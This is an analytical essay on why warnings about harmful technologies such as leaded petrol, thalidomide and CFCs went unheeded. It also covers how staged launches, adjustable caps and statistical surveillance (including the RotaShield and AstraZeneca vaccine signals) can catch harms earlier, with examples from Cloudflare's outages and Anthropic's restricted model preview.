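Leaded petrol is one of many cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a history of harmful technologies published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. In most of the cases, people gave early warnings but nobody took preventive action. UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, a United Nations summary of the second volume, says the signs were often "suppressed or ignored".

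Suppressed warnings and ignored warnings need different remedies. A warning is suppressed when a company hides its own results or pays for research designed to create doubt. According to Irish Environment, an environmental news site, the second volume also points out that people with a stake in a technology carry out many of the official assessments of its risks. Independent research can help with that. But officials also ignored public warnings, such as Henderson's, because they took a lack of proof to mean that the product was safe. The Ohio study was the main ground for letting sales resume, though it could hardly have found a disease that takes ten years to develop.

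Critics said the first volume included only warnings that had turned out to be right. The European Environment Agency acknowledged the gap and included a chapter on false alarms in the second volume. According to The Nature Institute, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who wrote the chapter, examined 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators had acted against a harmless product or an imaginary danger. They accepted only four as false alarms. Most of the others were real risks, questions that science had not yet settled, or scares that had never led to regulation.

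One of the four false alarms led the United States to vaccinate about 45 million people in late 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came. A few hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. A false alarm can therefore do physical harm, especially if the response is a rapid launch. Another was southern corn leaf blight, presumably included because the 1971 outbreak was mild. That was mostly luck with the weather, so calling it a false alarm seems harsh, since a warning about a one-in-three risk can be correct even if the harm doesn't happen.

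Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They had no list of all precautionary decisions, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which such decisions turn out to be unnecessary. False alarms are also hard to discover, because people rarely keep studying a product after a ban and nobody can observe the harm it would have done. A harmless chemical may therefore still be counted as a danger averted decades after regulators banned it.

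Studying only disasters also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose scientists issue 200 warnings in a decade and ten of them are right. A historian who studies the ten disasters will find an ignored early warning in every one, but a regulator who had acted on all 200 warnings would have acted unnecessarily 190 times. Whether that would have been foolish depends on how the losses from those 190 actions compare with the losses from the ten disasters, which cannot be determined from either volume.

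The historical record leaves out most dangers that were caught early and all harms that nobody has discovered yet. Drug companies abandon most candidate medicines during trials, often before the public has heard of them, and few people write histories of dangers that a routine test caught. The delays in the famous cases therefore can't be treated as an average or an upper limit, but they show that action can take decades even when the evidence is public and institutions are functioning normally.

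### More chemicals than anyone can assess

Histories of single products also obscure the difficulty of choosing which products to investigate. A 2020 survey of official inventories counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for sale. Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* that companies are making and releasing new substances faster than the world can assess and monitor them. They therefore argue that humanity has crossed a planetary boundary, a limit beyond which it risks destabilising the Earth's natural systems.

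Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary"*, replies that the original paper found a limit of society, not of the planet. Slow testing shows that people don't know whether the chemicals are safe, not that the Earth can't tolerate them. This seems right, though Kunnas also thinks that humanity has probably crossed the natural limit as well. Society's limit is more useful for estimating response times. If companies introduce 1,000 substances a year and laboratories can assess 500, the backlog after 20 years is 10,000, and clearing it would take another 20 years even if companies introduced nothing new. A harm that a proper study would easily detect can then go unnoticed for decades because the study hasn't begun.

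Researchers have since disagreed about what limit to set. In 2023 another group proposed that the only safe amount of untested synthetic substances is zero. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, call this unattainable and undesirable because societies depend on many of these substances. They propose instead to track how much industry produces, how much accumulates in the environment and in living things, and what effects the substances have. Production figures give the earliest warning, but they are the least directly tied to harm, and companies often keep them confidential. Effects are the most relevant measure, but they appear last.

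Even the ozone treaty has trouble with monitoring. Countries report lower emissions of HFC-23, an industrial gas, than scientists infer from air measurements. The treaty's members discussed this persistent gap at their November 2026 meeting. They could not agree on arrangements for new measuring stations in regions that have few, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Why some responses were quicker

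| Case | First wide use | First credible warning | Accepted proof | Halt | Recovery | Warning to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1930s in refrigerators, 1950s in sprays | 1974 | 1987–88 | 1996 in developed countries, 2010 in the rest | Expected by the 2070s over Antarctica | 22 to 36 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1922 | About 1980 | 1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | Blood lead falls within years, but lost IQ points don't come back | 74 to 99 years |
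| Thalidomide | 1957–58 | 1961 for birth defects | 1961–62 | November 1961 in West Germany, September 1962 in Japan | None for the children affected | Two weeks to ten months |
| Withdrawn medicines launched after 1960 (medians) | At launch | 4 years after launch | Often case reports only | 3 years after the warning, in the first country | Depends on the reaction | 3 years or more |

A substitute seems to help most if the existing producers can profit from it. Spray cans worked with other propellants, thalidomide was one of many sedatives, and DuPont could sell new coolants to its CFC customers. Leaded petrol also had a substitute from the start, since Midgley's team knew that alcohol stops knocking. But anyone could make alcohol, whereas General Motors and its partners held patents on the lead additive, so their profits depended on customers not switching.

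Having few producers can also either speed up action or delay it. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators knew whose cooperation they needed, and DuPont's change of position in 1988 made a full phase-out much easier. For decades one company, Ethyl, supplied nearly all the additive for leaded petrol in the United States, and it had both the money and the motive to defend the product. A single firm that controls a product can stop making it quickly, but only if it wants to or can be forced to.

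Action came fastest when people could see the victims, and it addressed only the harm they could see. Photographs of children without arms ended thalidomide sales. The deaths of refinery workers in 1924 led to bans on leaded petrol within weeks, but sales later resumed, and the lasting result was safer factories. In 1987 nobody could point to a victim of the ozone hole, but maps of the hole and the fear of skin cancer probably had the same effect, so a visible measurement can sometimes take the place of a visible victim.

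The cause was easiest to establish where the injury was rare. Missing limbs are so unusual that a few dozen cases in one city were enough for Lenz, while a loss of a few IQ points is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between children. With so few past warnings to compare, nobody can separate the effect of an obvious cause on how quickly people acted from that of a good substitute or a cooperative producer. Leaded petrol suggests a way to establish a cause when everyone is already exposed. The fall in blood lead after 1976 was strong evidence because exposure was changing while most other conditions stayed the same. If a product has reached everybody and its makers suspect a slow harm, withdrawing it first from some randomly chosen regions would create the comparison group that the worldwide launch eliminated.

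## Choosing how fast to expand a launch

Keeping a comparison group while a product spreads is easier than creating one later by taking the product away from people. But everyone who waits loses the benefits of a useful product. Three economic models weigh that loss against the risk of irreversible harm. Their recommendations differ, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

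### If time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some sectors can't switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might not be able to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

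Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ₀ is the initial chance and λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one, the chance after t quiet years is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a technology will eventually cause a disaster, and that such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

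A sector should switch once its gain this year is greater than the loss it should expect from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

aN − O > μλη · [O/(r − g) + (D − a)N/(r − G)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and a is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the permanent loss if it can't. The first part is the old technology's output, and the second is the damage D from the new technology minus what that technology still produces. The formula adds up future years using the discount rate r and the growth rates g and G of the old and new technologies.

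Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that starts out equal to the old one and improves by 2.6% a year instead of 2%. If a disaster occurred, half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years, switching raises output by 13%. The expected loss is then 11% of output in the safest sector, which should switch, and 78% in the most dangerous, which should wait. All sectors have switched after about 40 years.

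If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, this takes almost 60 years. The wait is longer for a better technology for two reasons. First, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, faster growth makes the distant future count for more. In the formula, permanent damage counts 71 times as much as one year's damage at 2.6% growth, and 500 times as much at 3.8%. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. Only the dangerous sectors should wait longer, though. The safest ones should start earlier with the faster-improving technology, after about nine years instead of 18. And if a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

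These figures are not forecasts. If a disaster would take two years to arrive instead of 20, then under the same formula every sector would switch within about 12 years. How long to wait therefore depends heavily on how quickly harm would appear, which is usually unknown for a new technology.

Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. High-risk sectors may also adopt it before low-risk ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on using the technology would slow every sector down without changing the order. A regulator could change the order by letting low-risk sectors choose freely and keeping the technology out of high-risk ones until a set date.

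### If harm shows only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few of them use the technology. That may be true of a flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but doctors discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects only because pregnant women took it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm is discovered only if people use the product.

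The model has two periods. In the first, a share x of all potential users gets the product. The chance that the product is harmful is μ. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if harmful, a larger damage d. If the product is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out by the end of the first period equals x, so a launch to half of all users has a 50% chance of revealing the harm. Benefits and damage in the second period count δ times as much as in the first.

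Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, δ is 0.9 and the chance of harm is 20%. If people can stop using the product, it is best to give it to everyone at once. The first period is then worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 on average. By the end of it, everyone knows whether the product is safe. They keep it in the 80% of cases where it is, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for a total of 0.92. If nobody gets the product in the first period, nobody learns anything, and launching it in the second is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

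Launching to everyone is worthwhile as long as b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, which means

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With these numbers the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs it describes give a plus.) If the chance of harm is between 25% and 39%, the first period makes a loss on average, but what people learn from it is worth more than the loss.

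If people can't stop using the product, those who got it in the first period remain exposed even after they learn that it is harmful. The total value of launching to a share x is then

x(b − μd) + δ(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x − δμ(d − b)x²

The third term is the value of what people learn, and the last is the damage to users who are stuck. The value is highest at

x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)]

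which is 0.74/1.08, or about 69%. Launching to 69% of users is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for launching to everyone. The best first step changes with the chance of harm:

| Chance that the product is harmful | Best first step if people can stop using it | Best first step if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20% | Everyone | 69% of users |
| 28% | Everyone | 42% of users |
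| 35% | Everyone | Nobody |
| 45% | Nobody | Nobody |

This is a good argument against delay for its own sake, but it assumes that 1% of users have only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. In a market of a billion people, 1% is ten million, who would reveal many harms almost as well as the whole billion. Suppose they have a 90% chance of doing so. If people can't stop using the product, starting with 1% is then worth 0.66, compared with 0.43 for starting with 69%. Even if they can stop, the small start is better once the chance of harm is 30%, at 0.55 compared with 0.43 for a full launch. Gans also favours more small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

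Testing without any users can be worth more than either. In Gans's model, if a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful product in the first period, holding the product back until the test is done is worth 0.45 in the irreversible case, slightly more than the best partial launch. But Gans points out that laboratory tests detect direct effects better than effects that emerge once everybody changes their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but still change how people behave once it is widely used.

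The other weak point is the word "reversible". West German pharmacies stopped selling thalidomide within two weeks of Lenz's warning, but that didn't help the children who were already affected. Gans's model does count the damage from the first period, so a large enough d rules out a launch even if people can stop it later. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, a full launch is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 0.2%. After extinction, there would be no second period in which people could use what they had learned.

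People also need an alternative to return to if a technology proves harmful. Gans notes that by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible, and recommends public funding for alternatives that the market neglects. In the corn blight, the old seed was such an alternative.

### An adjustable speed limit

People learn about most technologies both from use and from the passage of time, because some side effects appear only after enough people have used a product for long enough. *Technology Speed Limits*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, therefore includes both kinds of learning. In its model, a regulator faces a company that may know more about the technology and is more willing to take risks, either because others bear much of the harm or because it keeps a large share of the gains. The model also assumes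 that nobody can scale the technology back down once it has grown.

At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and caps expansion at that level. The company may expand more slowly. As evidence comes in, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged, but never lowers it, because expansion can't be reversed. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of caps, taxes or subsidies has a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks.

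If the company has no extra information, the regulator can't do better than run the expansion itself, and the cap works at least as well. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has seen a reason for caution or is waiting for news. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so any reason good enough to slow the company down is also good enough for society, and the regulator doesn't need to know what it is.

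Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may speed up or slow down just to influence the change.

The guarantee depends on the regulator's knowledge, because it doesn't show what the cap should be. A regulator who badly underestimates a danger will set the cap too high. The cap can rise quickly if the evidence is reassuring. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the pause in AI development proposed in a 2023 open letter was premature, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm.

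A simpler rule may be enough for a single product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and then release or withdraw it based on the trial results. They find that taxes on expected harm don't work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

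### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare was already releasing its software in stages when two faults took down much of its network in late 2025. New software went first to the company's employees, then to free customers and finally to growing shares of everyone else, and the system could undo a release automatically. But configuration changes, which alter the settings of software already in use, went out without these precautions and reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

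Cloudflare had two outages in late 2025 after sending changes to data centres in hundreds of cities at once, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). On 18 November, an automatic update to its bot-detection system caused serious network failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change to a security tool made 28% of the applications behind the network fail for about 25 minutes.

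Cloudflare could reverse the changes, and the faults appeared only in use. In Gans's model, those conditions favour launching to everyone at once. But a small share of Cloudflare's traffic would have revealed either fault, so a short first stage would have avoided most of the damage with almost no downside.

The outages also lasted longer than necessary because Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products. When the network failed, security checks kept some engineers from using the tools they needed to repair it. On 18 November, many customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down.

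In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the reforms it began after the outages. It built a system, Snapstone, which bundles configuration changes into packages and releases most of them gradually. Each team must define in advance what counts as success or failure, how the release should expand and what to do if it fails. If a step fails, the system automatically returns to the previous version. Servers that receive a file they can't read now keep using the last good one.

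Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. The least critical groups get updates first and more often, and the most critical ones get them more slowly. Under this system, the service that runs customers' own code went through more than 50 releases in one week. That pace requires short steps, so the method can catch faults that show within minutes or hours, but not harms that take months to develop.

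Cloudflare set up emergency access, independent of the normal login systems, to 18 important services. More than 200 employees practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That seems plausible for the 2025 faults, but the next fault may be a kind that the automatic checks don't measure.

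### Giving defenders a head start

A launch can also be staged by type of user. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave selected technology and security firms a preview of its most advanced model, Claude Mythos, to strengthen their defences, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic feared the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. The public did not get access, but more than 40 organisations did through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

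The software developer Simon Willison supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He points out that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone with the model could look for such flaws, either to repair them or to break in. Giving it to defenders first let them start repairs before attackers had the same tool.

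In a normal staged launch, the first users show whether the product is safe. Project Glasswing was instead meant to make the world safer before the model reached everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension of their model, where a dangerous technology can become safe over time as people develop remedies. They assume that it becomes safe more slowly the more widely it has spread.

The head start was short. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Given the rate of AI progress, Willison expected that such abilities would not stay rare for long. Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, two months after the preview. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model,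 according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A head start helps only if software maintainers have the time and staff to fix the flaws that defenders find.

### Objections to staging

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* collected many of the objections to staged launches. For this 2024 study, 76 experts rated 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI. Most worked at universities or non-profit organisations, and only about 8% in industry. They were told to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so their ratings probably overstate how well staging would work in practice. Even so, staging was not among the study's eight priority measures, which included independent audits and reports of safety incidents.

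**Some harms appear only at scale.** A thousand people with an AI tutor won't change how a country's schools set exams, but ten million might. Such effects are especially hard to see when the first users are spread thinly across the world. It can therefore be better to give the product to nearly everyone in a few towns or regions, and to nobody in some similar ones, and compare the two. This can reveal how people react to one another's use, but not the effects on national elections or world markets. Those effects may appear only late in a launch, so its last steps need as much care as its first.

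**Attackers wait for the full release.** A first stage without incidents is therefore good evidence about accidents but poor evidence about misuse. The company has to look for misuse in other ways, such as paying experts to attack the product. It can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic did. If the product will eventually be free to download, the company can't withdraw it after that, so staging can help only before the files are public. The study's definition of staging includes such a period of controlled access.

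**Early access is unequal.** Large technology firms were among the first to use Mythos Preview, and organisations without access had to rely on others to find flaws in the software they used. Going first can also mean bearing more of the risk, as Cloudflare's free customers do when they get many updates before paying ones. If early access is mainly a benefit, a company can choose the first users by lottery, which also gives it a better comparison group. First users who mainly take on risk should know about it and be able to refuse.

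A company that holds back for six months may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't, and if the competitor's product has the same fault, the public is exposed anyway. This is a strong objection to relying on individual companies' restraint, and a good argument for a cap that applies to every company. Several experts in the survey doubted that companies under competitive pressure would stop even after crossing an agreed risk limit. Until there is a cap, a company can still stage its launch if the steps are short or its product is clearly ahead. A delay can be useful even if rivals catch up, as long as someone uses the time to prepare.

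**Security fixes lose value if they are late.** Cloudflare made its December 2025 change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Attackers can study a published flaw while customers wait for the repair. The same risk was a concern in October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used in much of the web, issued emergency fixes.

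A simple comparison shows how long a fix can wait. Let p be the chance that the fix itself is faulty, F the cost to a customer if it is, a the chance per hour that attackers break into an unprotected customer's system, and A the cost of a break-in. If a first stage lasting h hours would catch any fault in the fix, it is worthwhile for most customers as long as

p · F > a · h · A

Suppose a fix has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an outage, and a break-in does 50 times as much harm as an outage. If attackers reach one unprotected customer in 100,000 each hour, the first stage can last up to ten hours. If they reach one in 1,000, it can last only six minutes. Urgency therefore justifies shortening the stages, but rarely skipping them. Both of Cloudflare's faulty changes broke the network within seconds, so even a six-minute first stage would probably have caught them.

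Staging plans also tend to overlook their effect on product development. If companies expect long delays or heavy liability, they may not develop some products at all. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of the makers' legal liability. Some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, but others would have helped patients. A regulator can reduce this problem by announcing early what evidence it will require, so that a safe product doesn't get stuck between steps.

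### How large each step should be

The first step has to be small enough that its failure would be bearable and large enough to reveal the harms the company is worried about.

When setting the upper limit on the size of the first step, it is safest to assume that the product has a fault that hurts every user. If hospitals could treat at most 50,000 people for a serious injury from a new medical product, the first step should include no more than 50,000 users. For the lower limit, about 3/p users are needed for a 95% chance of at least one case, where p is the chance that a user is harmed. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 requires about 30,000 users, which is within the upper limit. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 requires about 300,000, which is too many for a first step, so the company would have to look for earlier signs of the harm or do more tests without users. If the illness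 is already common, a single case may go unnoticed, and many more users are needed.

Later steps can be larger because the earlier ones have ruled out the most common harms. Suppose a company wants to go from 10,000 users to 1 billion and waits four weeks after each step. Doubling the number of users each time takes 17 steps and 68 weeks, while multiplying it by ten takes five steps and 20 weeks.

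A launch that has harmed no one so far can be expanded tenfold with limited risk. If no user out of 100 million has been harmed, the rate is probably below 3 in 100 million, so the same harm should affect fewer than about 30 people out of a billion. This estimate assumes that each person's risk doesn't depend on how many others use the product, and that the company would have noticed a case. If the danger is an overloaded network, a market crash or an attack that is worthwhile only with a very large number of victims, the risk can rise sharply in the last step. Smaller steps near the end make sense for such products.

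### How long to wait

Each step should last longer than the latency plus the response time, as in the exposure calculation for Launch C. The waiting time starts when the last users in that step begin to use the product regularly, because people who have signed up but not yet opened an app can't show whether it is safe.

A company usually can't wait ten years between steps, so it has to decide how slow to appear a harm can be and still be caught before the next step. It could set different waiting times for different uses. For example, it could release a chatbot for office work after a month of trials, but keep it out of most schools until the first pupils to try it have used it for a full school year. This follows Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to start in the sectors where irreversible damage would be lowest. To guard against harms that might take even longer to appear, the company has to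 keep some people unexposed.

A company should wait longer before expanding a launch if new information makes a long latency more likely. For example, a first case that appears 11 weeks into a 12-week step suggests that more cases may still be coming, so the company should not expand just because it has reached the planned date.

### Conditions for the next step

Companies should write down the conditions for expanding before the launch, when nobody yet has disappointing results to explain away. An absence of complaints isn't enough, because it may only mean that nobody is looking. The conditions could be:

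- Enough people have used the product for the full waiting time, including the kinds of people who will join in the next step.
- The measurements chosen in advance are complete, and the statistical tests at each step show no harm above the agreed limit.
- Somebody has halted the product in a rehearsal, within the response time assumed in the plan and without using any system that the product could disable.
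- The older method still works, and people who want to return to it can do so.
- The hospitals, engineers or others who would deal with a failure can cope with the number of users in the next step.

If any of these conditions isn't met, the launch should not expand further. Cloudflare's system also returns to the previous version when a check fails. This is sensible for software, where a false alarm may cause only a few hours' delay, but a hospital that has to change its treatment whenever a check fails may put patients at risk. The limits should therefore be strict where going back causes little disruption and the possible damage is large.

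A major update should start again at the first step, because nobody has used the new version yet, no matter how many people have the old one.

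## Monitoring for harms nobody predicted

A company's conditions for expanding a launch can cover only the harms it thought to measure. To find other harms, somebody has to collect reports of unusual events among users, estimate how many would have happened anyway, and judge whether the excess is too large to be chance.

The number of cases to expect by coincidence is

E = n · r · w

Here n is the number of people exposed, r the normal yearly rate of the illness, and w the period after exposure, in years. If a million people start using a product, and the illness normally strikes 50 people in 100,000 each year, about ten of the million will fall ill in their first week for unrelated reasons. With an expected number of 10, chance usually produces between 4 and 16 cases, so 30 would be a strong signal. But 20 extra cases would go unnoticed if the illness were common enough that the expected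 number was 1,000, because chance alone can move that count by about 60 in either direction.

A narrow category of illness therefore reveals a rare harm better than a broad category does, but monitors have to know which one to choose. They can avoid choosing by having a computer check every combination of product and illness in a database of reports. If bowel obstructions make up 5% of the reports about one vaccine and 0.1% of the reports about all others, the combination is worth investigating, even if nobody knows how many people received each vaccine. This method can find only harms that fit one of the database's categories and that somebody thought worth reporting.

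### How many users it takes

The minimum size of a launch's first step came from what statisticians call the rule of three. If each user has a chance p of being harmed, the chance that n users include no case is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If n users show no cases of a harm, monitors can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%. A trial of 10,000 people with no cases is still consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 3,300.

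With 300,000 users, monitors would probably see at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 100,000, but one case rarely convinces anybody. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, they would need about 630,000 users, or twice as many if only half of the cases are reported. They also have to observe these users for longer than the harm takes to appear.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

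Monitors usually test their data every week or month, because waiting for a final result would expose more people. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with 100 tests it is about 37%. If the monitors never stop testing, they will eventually get a false alarm.

Sequential tests correct for this. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method during the Second World War, and a simple version for counting cases works like this:

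1. Choose the size of harm to look for, such as a product that multiplies the rate of an illness by k = 2.
2. At each look, count the cases so far, c, and calculate the expected number E for the same people over the same period.
3. Calculate how much better the higher rate explains the data than the normal rate does: L = k^c · e^(−(k − 1)E).
4. Raise the alarm if L reaches 20.

If the product is harmless, L behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and makes only fair bets, so its average value is 1 at every look. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. If the monitors raise an alarm only when L reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often they look.

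The price is a later alarm, because the test requires more cases:

| Expected cases | Cases needed if monitors look only once | Cases needed if they can look at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 19 |

American vaccine monitors use a variant that doesn't require them to choose k in advance. At each look, it uses the value of k that fits the data best, with a higher threshold to compensate.

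Neither version corrects for searching through many illnesses. Monitors who follow 1,000 illnesses with a 5% false-alarm rate for each can expect up to 50 false alarms. If they lower the rate to 1 in 10,000, L has to reach 10,000, and an alarm requires 28 cases instead of 19 when 10 are expected. A harm that somebody suspected in advance can therefore trigger an alarm sooner than one nobody thought of.

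### RotaShield: a harm that monitors were counting

Vaccine surveillance is the best-developed system of this kind. On 31 August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and was killing about 600,000 young children a year worldwide. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 in the comparison group developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. The difference could easily have been chance. RotaShield turned out to cause about one extra case per 10,000 infants, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, so trials of that size would produce only about one extra case on average. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines enrolled more than 60,000 infants in each trial to detect a risk this small, as *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent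 Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* explains.

Monitors still knew from the RotaShield trials to count cases of intussusception. The vaccine's label listed it as a possible side effect, and VAERS, the national database for reports of illness after vaccination, got a search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. Doctors and parents can send reports to VAERS, and manufacturers must pass on any they receive.

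VAERS, the US system for reporting possible vaccine side effects, received the first report of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage, on 18 December 1998. By 7 July 1999 it had received 15, after about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared these reports with the normal rate in New York, 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. At that rate, 14 to 16 infants would have developed the blockage within a week of a dose by coincidence. Only 12 of the reported cases had occurred that soon, so comparing the two numbers alone would have suggested that the vaccine was not causing harm.

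The agency knew that doctors report only some cases, and other features of the reports were suspicious. In the previous eight years, VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine. Thirteen of the 15 infants had fallen ill after the first of three doses, and most within a week. Two small studies also suggested a risk. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this was based on one child, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, all five vaccinated infants with the condition had fallen ill within two weeks of a dose.

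On 16 July 1999, 210 days after the first report and 319 days after licensing, the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine. None of its evidence was statistically significant yet. Postponing vaccination carried unusually little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

Larger studies confirmed the suspicion. In one, infants were about 30 times as likely as unvaccinated infants to develop the blockage three to seven days after their first dose, and in another they were 37 times as likely (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*). The first study covered 463,277 children, of whom only 56,253 had received RotaShield and the other 88% served as the comparison group. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

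By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of intussusception, although doctors had stopped giving the vaccine in July. Investigators confirmed 98 of them. In 60 of the confirmed cases, the illness began within a week of vaccination, compared with 7 to 16 expected by chance, according to *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001). Most of these children must have received the vaccine before the suspension, but their doctors reported the illness only after the warning. The number of reports about a product therefore depends partly on how much attention the danger has already received, so a low number is weak evidence of safety.

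### AstraZeneca: a harm hidden in a broad category

The clotting disorder caused by AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine was unexpected, and the trials had given no sign of it. Patients had blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, and few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Britain eventually recorded about 15 reports per million first doses, or 1 in 66,000. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 200,000 vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of at least one case.

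The European Union authorised the vaccine on 29 January 2021. The first patient diagnosed with the disorder was a 49-year-old Austrian woman who received her dose on 17 February, according to Medicom's *COVID-19 vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia discovery and diagnosis*. She entered hospital on the tenth day and died on the eleventh. On 7 March, Austria suspended the batch involved.

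The next day, an analysis compared all reported blood clots with the number expected by chance and found no excess, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021). The analysis was probably right about clots in general, but it could not have detected a few dozen extra cases of a rare kind. Ordinary clots are so common that British regulators expected several hundred by coincidence among the people vaccinated in Britain.

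Doctors and national agencies found the signal by noticing that the patients were unusual. Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March, 41 days after the European authorisation. Norway warned other countries on 13 March about three health workers, aged 30 to 49, with brain clots and low platelets. Two days later, German regulators reported six women aged 20 to 49 with clots of this kind, more than expected by chance. The European Medicines Agency then narrowed its investigation from all clots to this combination.

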